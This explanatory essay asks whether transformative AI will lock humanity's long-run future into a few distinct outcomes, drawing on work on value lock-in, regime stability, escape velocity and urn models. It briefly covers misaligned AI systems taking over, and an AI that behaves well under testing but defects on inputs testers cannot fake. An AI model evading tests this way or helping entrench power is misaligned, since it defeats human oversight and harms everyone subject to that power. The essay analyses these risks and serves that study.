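# Will transformative AI leave a few distinct long-run futures, and can collective debate choose between them?

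## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition along these lines in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with three other definitions and found all four somewhat ambiguous. They still preferred the term to the alternatives because it concerns a system's effects on the world rather than how closely its abilities match a person's. Software that automated most laboratory science would qualify even if it lacked other human abilities.

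Two related terms do concern ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can, so one system could replace both a firm's accountants and its programmers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It would far outperform physicists, generals and diplomats at their own work, just as chess engines already far outperform the world champion at chess.

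Some writers hold that transformative AI will narrow humanity's long-run future to a small set of sharply different outcomes, that public debate and contingent choices now will decide which one follows, and that positions between the extremes will not last. On such an account humanity might end up replaced by its machines, or under the permanent rule of whoever controlled them first, or in a world that has given up superintelligence for good, and any cautious halfway arrangement would slide into one of these. (The AI researcher Hugo de Garis held an early version.)

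Few people assert all of this at once, but parts of it are common. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to gain unassailable power over everyone else, the second expects humanity to lose control and probably die out, and the third expects AI to take over many jobs while leaving states and economies recognisable. The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge between the camps. It comes from the AI company Conjecture and from ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The idea that humanity can choose is plainest in Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, a campaign essay that urges humanity to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence while it still can.

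The view divides into five claims:

1. The long-run future becomes fixed soon after transformative AI arrives.
2. The outcomes at which it can become fixed are few.
3. Those outcomes are distinct, with no stable states between them.
4. Contingent human choices decide which outcome follows.
5. People make those choices through collective debate.

The division matters because the whole view is less likely to be true than any one of its claims. Suppose someone gives the first claim a 70% chance, and gives each later claim a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. They should then give the whole view about a 17% chance. The 70% is only an illustration, but someone could find every claim likely and still have good reason to think the whole view is probably false.

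### What it means for a future to be fixed

The long-run trajectory is the broad course of civilisation over centuries and longer, not the individual events along the way. It includes whether people in the year 5000 live under one government or many, but not the result of next year's elections, unless a great deal turns out to depend on them. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a philosophy working paper, describes history as a path through the space of all the states the world could be in at a given moment. A "persistent state", such as human extinction, is a region of that space that the world, once inside, will probably not leave for an extremely long time.

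A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on early events that could have gone differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented for typewriters in 1878 and is still the standard layout long after typewriters fell out of common use. A different patent might have led to a different standard.

Lock-in is the stronger notion. It is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This follows a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls that definition the best available. The essay's example is a contest between the United States and China for world hegemony after the creation of superintelligence. Whoever won, the form of government might keep changing for centuries,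 but the victory would have ruled out many futures. So lock-in in this sense does not require society to stop changing. It also does not require anyone to be trapped, since rulers who could change course but never want to will produce the same result. Lock-in comes in degrees, and there is no sharp line between it and ordinary path dependence.

Definitions of lock-in vary, even within one author's work. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, cites an interview in which Finnveden says that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The hegemony example could fail this test of stability, because no particular form of government need last. It could still count as lock-in under the definition he wrote with Riedel and Shulman.

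Irreversible change is a much weaker condition still. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat "practically irreversible" change as the core of what makes any technology transformative. Electricity easily meets that standard, because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade badly enough to cause catastrophic loss of life. But electrified countries have been fascist, communist and liberal, and some have been all three in turn. To settle the future in a way that electricity did not, AI would have to do something more, such as enforce a set of rules without ever deteriorating or changing its goals.

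If it does, the future could be fixed at any of a million values. A world power with an obedient AGI could have it enforce a constitution of any length and content. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes the same point with a dictator whose global regime never falls. The resulting society could be the worst possible, the best possible or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wants.

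It is just as easy to imagine the reverse, with only two possible outcomes and neither fixed in the lifetime of anyone alive today. For example, humanity might eventually have to either settle the galaxy or die out on Earth, but which one happens could stay undecided for another hundred thousand years.

### Few outcomes, and gaps between them

An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Forethought compares such a system to a ball rolling over hilly ground. The ball may go up and down for a while, but it ends in some valley, and a light push will not get it out. Forethought also uses the example of a roulette wheel, where the result is unpredictable during the spin but settled once the ball drops into a slot.

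The roulette wheel also shows that "few" and "distinct" are separate conditions. The ball cannot come to rest on the ridge between two slots, so the outcomes are distinct, but a European wheel has 37 of them and a wheel could have ten thousand. Similarly, if a civilisation could adopt any of ten thousand constitutions, each self-enforcing and closed to amendment, its long-run futures would be distinct but not few.

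Outcomes can also fall into a few kinds and still vary continuously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government, a dictator with an AI police force, or an AI. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and compete, as they do at present. Forethought describes how such a world could last. If star systems turn out to be far easier to defend than to conquer, each group could keep indefinitely whatever it first acquired. Although singleton and multipolar are only two categories, a power in the multipolar world might hold a tenth of the stars, an eleventh, or any other share, and each division would be equally stable.

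The number of possible futures depends on how coarsely one describes them. Amadori and colleagues' extinction camp includes scenarios in which people survive the collapse of civilisation or live in permanent subjugation. Their third camp ranges from partial automation of work to an economy in which humans are only owners and consumers. Anyone who says there are three possible futures needs to show that the differences within each one are small enough to ignore.

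One way to meet that demand is to group outcomes by how good they are. Bostrom has suggested that the idea of existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally drastic and permanent loss) is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply" into very good and very bad ones. Forethought calls the strict form of this idea Dichotomy, the claim that whatever anyone does, the value of the future will almost certainly land in one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high. The analogy is an object passing a planet, which either escapes or falls in.

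The same essay describes a case that the thought excludes. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. If a good future is worth 1, accepting the government yields 0.95 and refusing it yields 0.99 on average. The difference between the two surviving civilisations is permanent but mild. If futures like these are realistic, the outcomes are not distinct in value, even though they may be governed very differently.

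### Choosing, and choosing together

Even if the long-run future is path-dependent, people may not be able to choose the path, because an accident could settle it. For most of history, whether a ten-kilometre asteroid would wipe out humanity was a matter of luck. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey to track such objects, which had cost $71 million by 2012, and since then the outcome has depended partly on funding decisions. The claim about AI is that enough of the outcome already depends on human decisions, rather than luck, for collective debate to choose between futures.

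The future could become fixed at one of a few distinct outcomes even if collective debate cannot choose which one. Competition between firms or states might push every society into the same outcome whatever anyone preferred, or the technical difficulty of controlling a superintelligence might determine the outcome for everyone who builds one. The essay *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* expresses doubt that people can steer the future much at all.

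Choice can also matter when there are many possible outcomes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually displaces people from power, hardly anyone resists, and feedback only makes the danger worse. He expects alarmed publics to organise, others to organise against them, and the process to branch, stall or reverse. On this account, human agency widens the range of possible futures, which would support the claim that choices matter but count against the claim that outcomes are few. Jedlička admits that his historical parallels are mainly heuristic. They make the branching plausible but don't show how much of it to expect.

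The possible futures may seem few partly because of how people campaign. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three rival camps, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with entrenched injustice. Each camp treats the future as predetermined unless the world adopts its remedy, so each describes exactly two outcomes, but the two differ from camp to camp. Campaigners have good reason to present a choice between two futures, so the fact that many people describe such a choice is weak evidence that it exists.

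People could choose between long-run futures without collective debate. Five executives, for example, could choose between two futures in an afternoon with no public discussion, and their choice would still be human, contingent and perhaps final. C. S. Lewis had a similar worry in 1943, as a reader noted in a comment on the essay *The Choice Transition*. He imagined a ruling minority of "Conditioners" able to shape later generations as they pleased.

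The claim about debate depends on the claim about choice, because debate cannot select an outcome that no decision affects. It does not depend on the other three claims. For example, a parliament might debate AI for a year and pass a law that the next parliament repeals. Debate would have decided the matter, but not permanently.

The claim also partly mixes prediction with hope. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) states the aim of aligning "the universe's path into the future with the will of humanity". It also reports a growing sentiment that many existing institutions have little interest in that will, and says there is little reason to expect powerful AI systems to follow it unprompted. Someone could fully share the aim and still think the claim is false as a prediction.

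### How soon, and how much time to argue

Forecasts differ by decades. Amadori and colleagues report that some people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world predict superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029, while those who expect AI mainly to take over jobs tend to predict slower progress. In August 2025, Forethought cited Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, as giving AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100.

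Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The Metaculus odds are for one of several definitions of AGI, and a stricter one would give later dates. These are also forecasts of AGI or superintelligence, but transformative AI could come earlier if narrower systems prove powerful enough, or later if society is slow to put general ones to use.

The claim is partly about how technology changes societies. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the dispute between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not, to differing views of how technology has changed societies in the past. Better benchmarks alone will not settle this dispute.

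The spread matters a great deal for the claim about debate. From October 2026, Americans will elect a president once by the end of 2029 and five times before 2045.

A fast arrival would also make each of those years less useful. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe the pacing problem, in which governance tends to fall behind technology. Developers know more than regulators about what they are building and can pay far more for talent. Interest groups also slow new policy by lobbying to protect arrangements that benefit them. The Collingridge dilemma adds a further difficulty, because nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are visible they are hard to change. Debate is most useful in between, when people know enough to judge the effects and can still change them. That period can last decades for a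 slow technology, but if AI speeds up research itself, the period may end before a public inquiry has finished taking evidence.

Forethought expects AGI to set off explosive technological development, and thinks the world might move "quite suddenly" from an open future to one whose course seems clear. The deadline for debate could come even earlier, because a government that has secured its hold on power for ten years can use that time to secure it for another twenty.

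*Making AI Inevitable* notes that the belief that AI will be transformative creates pressure to develop it first, which hurries developers. Jedlička thinks expecting it to arrive fast could also provoke social upheaval before the technology is ready, in which case the debate would start early and be heated.

When AGI arrives is also partly a choice. Forethought suggests that governments could postpone it through international agreements or caps on computing power, to give humanity longer to deliberate. Those agreements would take time to negotiate, and if the shorter forecasts are right, there is little time left.

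## Why might transformative AI fix the long-run future?

Debate has a deadline only if something is about to become permanent, and no government so far has made much permanent. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Anyone who expects AI to make a political order permanent has to explain why it would last when earlier ones didn't.

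Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AI could store the values without loss, AI institutions could carry them out faithfully, and a dominant institution could stop anyone or anything from disrupting it. They assume AGI that is at least as cheap as human labour, but they don't assume superintelligence. They don't predict that anybody will build such an institution, and they allow that almost nobody may want one whose goals they could not later change.

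The paper defines lock-in as a sharp fall in the number of long-run outcomes that remain likely. "Likely" here means likely to an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still can't predict things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people. If it meant likely according to people alive today, they could "lock in" the future just by learning more about it.

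Human extinction is one example of lock-in. Another is a wave of space settlement in which independent groups leave in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. The paper's main concern is global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. One weakness of the definition, which the paper acknowledges, is that it doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly makes his first idea of a good society permanent from a thoughtful society whose views have stopped changing.

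### What used to bring regimes down

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have made states unstable, and think AGI could remove all of them.

One is interference from abroad, which includes more than invasion. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Under a world government, there would be no foreigners to fear or envy. No world government has ever existed, but that is weak evidence about the future, because for most of history nobody had the technology to run one.

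Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. AI systems do not age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places. It is unclear how much this would matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

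New technology has changed values too. Farming gathered people in large groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people have invented all the major technologies. It could stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weak rival overtake it.

The last source is rebellion. Many coups succeed because soldiers join them or don't resist. An army of AI systems that shared the regime's goals would resist.

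### Storing values without loss

Writing lets people influence a distant future, but it records very little of what they think. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing. A future institution could store its founders' whole minds through whole-brain emulation, a technology that would copy a person's brain into a computer. Later generations could then ask the founders new questions. Without emulation, the founders could still spend years explaining to an AI exactly what they meant and how they would settle thousands of borderline cases.

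Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly by keeping extra copies of the data and correcting any copy that disagrees with the rest. Suppose each copy of one bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption. A majority vote then has about a three-in-a-million chance of being wrong with three copies, and about one in a hundred million with five. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes work in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is huge.

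The method depends on errors in different copies being independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their case solid, and it is hard to disagree. But the method protects only the record, not agreement about what it means. Judges still dispute what the United States Constitution requires, for example, even though every word from 1787 survives.

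### Institutions that keep to their goals

Institutions today have to rely on people, who also want status, money and time with their families. AI systems might serve them more single-mindedly, but nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive methods to check its own. And the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' values. A founder might well prefer an AI with slightly different values that never change to a succession of human heirs whose values drift further with each generation.

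According to the paper, if people build AGI widely without solving the alignment problem, ordinary politics will probably not continue, and misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world. The paper leaves open whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AGI's values would stay stable, even if its makers got them right at the start. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". An old program can stop working because the systems around it have changed, even if its own code hasn't. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change.

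Finnveden and colleagues share part of this worry. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which experience can change, and an AGI's values might be similar. Error correction would not prevent such changes, because they would come from the system working properly. An AI with the goal of preserving democracy might learn so much about a changed world that it came to mean something different by "democracy".

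Their solution is to design an institution that doesn't drift even if its individual AI systems do. It would keep an untouched copy of the original AI and run it whenever a difficult question came up. It could also give several such copies the same evidence in different orders, and if their verdicts depended on the order, that would show that something had gone wrong. It could often reset the systems that did routine work. Systems that needed long experience would be supervised by others that had learned less and so had had less chance to change.

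A majority vote among many copies of an AI system would remove random drift, but it would not help if an argument changed every copy in the same way. The institution could have less-informed copies examine the reasoning of better-informed ones, and forbid any line of thought that reliably caused trouble. At the extreme, it could end philosophy or all technological progress.

Testing could also miss a disloyal system that misbehaves only when it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. The institution could watch a system closely whenever it receives such an input. It could also try to read the system's goals directly from its internal workings, though nobody knows how readable future AI will be.

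"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an institution could more likely than not practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. It expresses less confidence in this than in storage or defence, because its authors cannot identify every possible source of drift. Hanson's examples of firms and nations do not seem decisive, since no firm can reset its staff to the day they joined. His point about software is harder to answer. The surest way to stop a program from rotting is to stop everything around it from changing, and the paper expresses the most confidence about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth because such a civilisation could stagnate completely. The case for permanence is therefore strongest for a society willing to give up growth and inquiry, which many founders would not want to do.

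### Keeping rivals out

Suppose an institution has loyal AI systems and, for the moment, no military or economic equal. Could anything still bring it down?

Natural disasters probably could not end an AI civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk to humanity from them at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years, but an AI civilisation would be much hardier. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and blocking the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Diseases would not infect them. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but not for a billion years or more, which is ample time to settle other solar systems.

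To guard against rebels, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, about $10 an hour could rent at least as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, round-the-clock surveillance would cost about $88,000 per person per year. However, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and AGI would probably make society much richer. Much lighter control might also be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to found an independent power in space. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack in a centralised world might do worldwide damage that it could not do in a divided one.

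An institution that resists change could be a democracy rather than a tyranny. It could allow change only through elections, so that citizens could vote out any policy but nobody could abolish elections.

Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so the question is not really whether it could rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the main exception to their argument. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a regime that lasted a billion years would settle almost everything people ordinarily care about.

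A more serious difficulty is how an institution would become dominant in the first place. Finnveden and colleagues' claim that one could last for millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and arm it. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that this is close to assuming world peace. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could make agreement easier. States that disagree could jointly design an AI to represent a compromise between them, then give it the military power to enforce that compromise, so that neither side has to trust the other's future governments.

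The alternative is for one power to take over. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close to making this possible is "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. He has long been sceptical of foom. He was criticising *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who has since made his case in more detail.

### More ways to make things last

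In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adopts the argument about AI institutions and adds several other mechanisms. Some would give people more control over the future, and others would remove what used to disrupt their plans.

His main example of an AI institution is a constitution that an AGI enforces. The ruling power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it authority over every military and police robot. The ruling power then stores copies of the AGI in many places and regularly reloads the original to check that the working versions have stayed faithful, as if the Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way without a world government, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

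Immortality would let the same people keep power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But immortality does not stop competition, so a world of immortal rivals could be as turbulent as the present one. Hanson notes that until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time.

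People could also choose the values of those who come after them. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, and their makers would decide what they want. With enough technology, parents might also choose their children's values. A dictator could make citizens sincerely love the regime and would no longer need secret police. A free society might instil its current morality in every new mind and lose the fresh thinking that has often come from the young.

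Strong self-modification would extend this to living people. A religious zealot might make himself unable ever to doubt, and others might do something similar under social pressure. Some preferences would also last because they include a desire to keep them. Someone who made himself want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no reason to change back.

Several developments would make disruption less likely. At technological maturity, no new invention could overturn the social order, and long before that, AI advisers might help rulers avoid the mistakes that have ended many regimes. Concentrated power would remove outside competitors. MacAskill grants that a world dictator could reflect and give up power, so dictatorship would not guarantee any particular future. But he thinks such reflection is less likely because a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument.

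Rival powers could also reach a lasting stalemate if defence kept its advantage over attack, a condition called defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that wars between star systems would favour the defender. An invading fleet would need years to arrive, and the defenders could see it coming. They could also surround their system with dust, and even a speck would cause a violent explosion if it hit a ship travelling at close to the speed of light. Powers could claim their first star systems early, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to galaxies beyond it, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

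Defence-dominance would fix the division of territory, but not necessarily the rest of the future. Forethought's essay allows in a footnote that a world with frozen borders could still change a great deal, because ideas could spread across those borders.

A reader's comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's short summary of the essay, offers a simpler argument that does not depend on any single mechanism. Technological, economic and demographic change cause much of the change in values and institutions. After an explosive period of growth, all three will slow greatly, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. This seems right, but slow change can still add up to a lot over a million years, so the argument supports a long pause better than permanence.

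### How likely is it, and how soon?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. He bases the figure on his judgement rather than on data or a model.

The figure is also modest compared with the claim that the future becomes fixed soon after transformative AI arrives. A one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, would lower the expected variance by a third. A series of smaller events that were certain to narrow the range somewhat would have the same effect. In that case the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, would fall by only about 18%, and most of the uncertainty would remain.

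Finnveden and colleagues offer a reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will sooner or later enter one. At 0.1% a year, for instance, the probability is about 63% within a thousand years and over 99.99% within ten thousand. This argument doesn't show whether lock-in will happen soon.

The case for "soon" depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In the same summary, MacAskill gives it a better than one-in-three chance of starting within ten years. Many of the technologies described above would then arrive in quick succession. He also expects that a small lead would grow until one country or alliance was far stronger than all the others. Hanson would probably find this too close to foom. Their disagreement matters because if AI progress is gradual and every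 major power keeps up, world domination, the simplest route to lock-in, becomes much harder.

MacAskill thinks history suggests that people with the power to fix the long-run future would use it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to entrench himself as well as ideological ones. Finnveden and colleagues add a more sympathetic motive. If AI makes wars and revolutions happen many times faster, people may need extremely stable institutions just to live out their natural lives in safety. Once they had built such institutions, making them last a few thousand years longer might take little extra effort.

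### Lock-in escape velocity

A future could also become fixed before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A world government might use ten years in power to make it very likely that it will rule for the next twenty, then use those twenty to make another forty very likely. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, after an idea from research on ageing that people would start to live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy every year, even if no treatment could yet keep anyone alive for ever.

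Whether a regime reaches escape velocity depends on how fast its risk of falling declines. The figures below are illustrative and all start from a 10% chance that the regime falls in its first period.

| Risk of falling in later periods | Survives 10 periods | Survives 1,000 periods | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Falls slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) | 74% | 47% | 0% |
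| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The chance of surviving forever in the last row is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, or about 81%. A regime that survives the first four periods has already faced nearly all the risk it will ever face.

The slow decline is perhaps more surprising, because the regime is certain to fall in the end even though the risk keeps shrinking towards zero. Whether the regime can last for ever depends on the total of all the risks. With halving, the total never exceeds 20 percentage points (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), but with the slower decline it grows without limit. Forethought's essay states the condition in continuous time. If *h*(*t*) is the risk of falling at time *t*, the probability of surviving to time *T* is exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*), and the regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if the integral stays finite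 as *T* grows.

MacAskill's example may not meet this condition for escape velocity. If "very likely" means 90% for every term, the government is in the top row of the table and will eventually fall. But because its terms keep doubling, it would still have a 35% chance of lasting more than 10,000 years, which is longer than recorded history, and a 12% chance of lasting more than ten million.

The risk might not fall at all, let alone halve. The rulers might quarrel, or every copy of their AI might share a flaw nobody has found. If the risk never drops below some fixed level, even one in a thousand per period, they will eventually lose power.

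The same process could also work in humanity's favour. In a later post, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the leading country might pause advanced AI development for a month and use the time to decide whether it needed another month. One reader replied that it is less clear why one pause should lead to a longer one, because people who stop to reflect may change their motives, while a government that wants power goes on wanting it.

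MacAskill thinks escape velocity may already be possible, and that America's founders could turn out to have reached it. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and AI institutions then enforce those values, the US Constitution, written in 1787, will have shaped the very long run.

### Will the effects wash out?

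Some philosophers doubt that anything people do now could predictably improve the distant future. They suspect that the effects of present actions "wash out", meaning that after some point the actions make almost no predictable difference to how good the future is. Many of them make an exception for extinction, which seems permanent.

MacAskill thinks the exception is hard to defend. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. That leaves only about a one-in-four chance that it would stay empty, so preventing human extinction mostly affects who lives here. Anyone who cares about that is already comparing one distant civilisation with another, so they can't refuse on principle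 to compare a future under American leadership with one under Chinese leadership.

A sceptic can be consistent by giving up the exception, as Schwitzgebel does in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that nobody can be justified in thinking that even human extinction or a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad than good consequences a billion years from now. To show how easy it is to invent a case for almost anything, he imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens any survivors into being more careful. If their care cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century, the war raises humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks people have no good way to tell which of these stories to believe.

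This is a strong reason to be humble about steering the distant future, but it mostly doesn't weaken the argument for lock-in. Schwitzgebel asks whether people can foresee the value of what they do, and a regime could last a billion years even if nobody at its founding could know whether that would be good. One of his arguments depends on the possibility that ordinary actions keep having consequences forever. If he is right, the future might become fixed and people would still have no sound basis for choosing how.

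MacAskill's book favours a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson's greatest worry is that a central power strong enough to hold back competition for that long could itself fix the world's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. So although he doubts that AGI will soon let someone take over the world, he accepts that values could stop changing.

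### A wide variety of values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could stabilise many features of society, and could do so in "many different shapes". They contrast this with several other possibilities. The long-run outcome might be more or less settled already, because humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years, because evolution will drive intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest, or because moral reflection will reliably lead it to one particular goal. Or the future might stay unpredictable for ever.

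An institution might preserve, for example, democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some chosen group of people would have wanted. With stored minds, it could also preserve values too complex for anyone to write down. The one important exception is that if all careful thinkers would eventually reach similar moral conclusions, an institution could keep different values only if it refused to pursue some philosophical questions.

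Apart from that exception, the methods work equally well for any values. So even if Finnveden and colleagues are right about everything, they give a reason to think the future could become permanent, but no reason to think only a few futures are possible.

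## Would the possible outcomes be few and distinct?

A process can depend heavily on early accidents and still end in any of countless ways. Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. After a thousand draws, it is equally likely to hold any number from 1 to 1,001. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first few draws affect it far more than later ones do.

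In the 1980s, Brian Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski worked out what happens when the chance of adding a red ball depends in other ways on red's share, *x*. If the chance is *x*²/(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²), a colour that gets ahead gains more than its share of the new balls, and the urn ends up nearly all one colour. If the chance is 1 − *x*, the leading colour gains less than its share, and the urn settles at half and half.

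| Chance of adding a red ball | Chance when 60% are red | Where the urn ends |
|---|---|---|
| *x* (Pólya's urn) | 60% | Any share from 0 to 1 |
| *x*²/(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) | 69% | Nearly all red or nearly all blue |
| 1 − *x* | 40% | Half red, half blue |

Under any of these rules, red's share tends to rise when the chance of adding red is higher than the share, and to fall when the chance is lower. An attractor is a share that equals the chance and that the urn tends to return to after a small disturbance. A rule might have one attractor or several, and they need not be at the extremes. Pólya's urn has none, because the chance always equals the share, so the share has no tendency to return after a disturbance.

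The number of colours also matters. With a hundred colours and a version of the squaring rule, any of the hundred could win, so the outcomes would be distinct but not few.

This kind of process leaves a few distinct outcomes only if there are few contenders and the leaders gain a larger share of the new balls than they already hold. It is not enough for success to breed success, because that happens in Pólya's urn too. With AI, the balls might stand for computing power, weapons, star systems or minds with particular values, and each of these could follow a different rule.

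### A theory with two attractors

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that there are only two long-run outcomes. If AGI comes first, power will concentrate in competing hierarchies and stay there. If "decentralized collective intelligence" (networks that solve problems together with nobody in charge) comes first, cooperation will become permanent. Williams offers three mathematical models of why switching from one outcome to the other would be so hard, but none produces two stable outcomes without assuming them from the start.

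In the most general model, the speed at which intelligence becomes more centralised depends on how centralised it already is and on outside conditions such as regulation. Williams states that the formula for this speed has tipping points but never gives the formula. Depending on the formula, there could be one resting point or many.

Another model comes from evolutionary game theory. Let *x* be the fraction of agents that cooperate, *C* the payoff from cooperating and *D* the payoff from competing. Then *x* changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *D*). If the payoffs are fixed, the strategy with the higher payoff takes over from any starting mixture. There can be two attractors if *C* − *D* increases as more agents cooperate. With *C* − *D* = *x* − 0.5, for example, cooperation takes over if more than half of the agents cooperate at the start and dies out if fewer do. But with *C* − *D* =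 0.5 − *x*, the population settles at half cooperating and half competing. Williams assumes that early success reinforces itself and does not derive this from the payoffs.

In the last model, newcomers join a network. The chance that a newcomer joins the AGI side equals that side's share of all existing connections, which is the rule for Pólya's urn. Pólya's urn has no critical threshold, so the model does not support Williams's claim that beyond one, nearly all newcomers will join the AGI side and the rival network will be unable to recover. If the AGI side has 90 of the first 100 connections and each newcomer adds one, its final share will probably be between 84% and 96%, which is a lasting lead but not a monopoly.

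The theory might be right, and Williams proposes testing it with simulations and historical case studies. But it assumes that AGI brings centralisation. A world with thousands of independent AGIs would be AGI-first in timing but decentralised in structure, and the theory has no obvious category for it.

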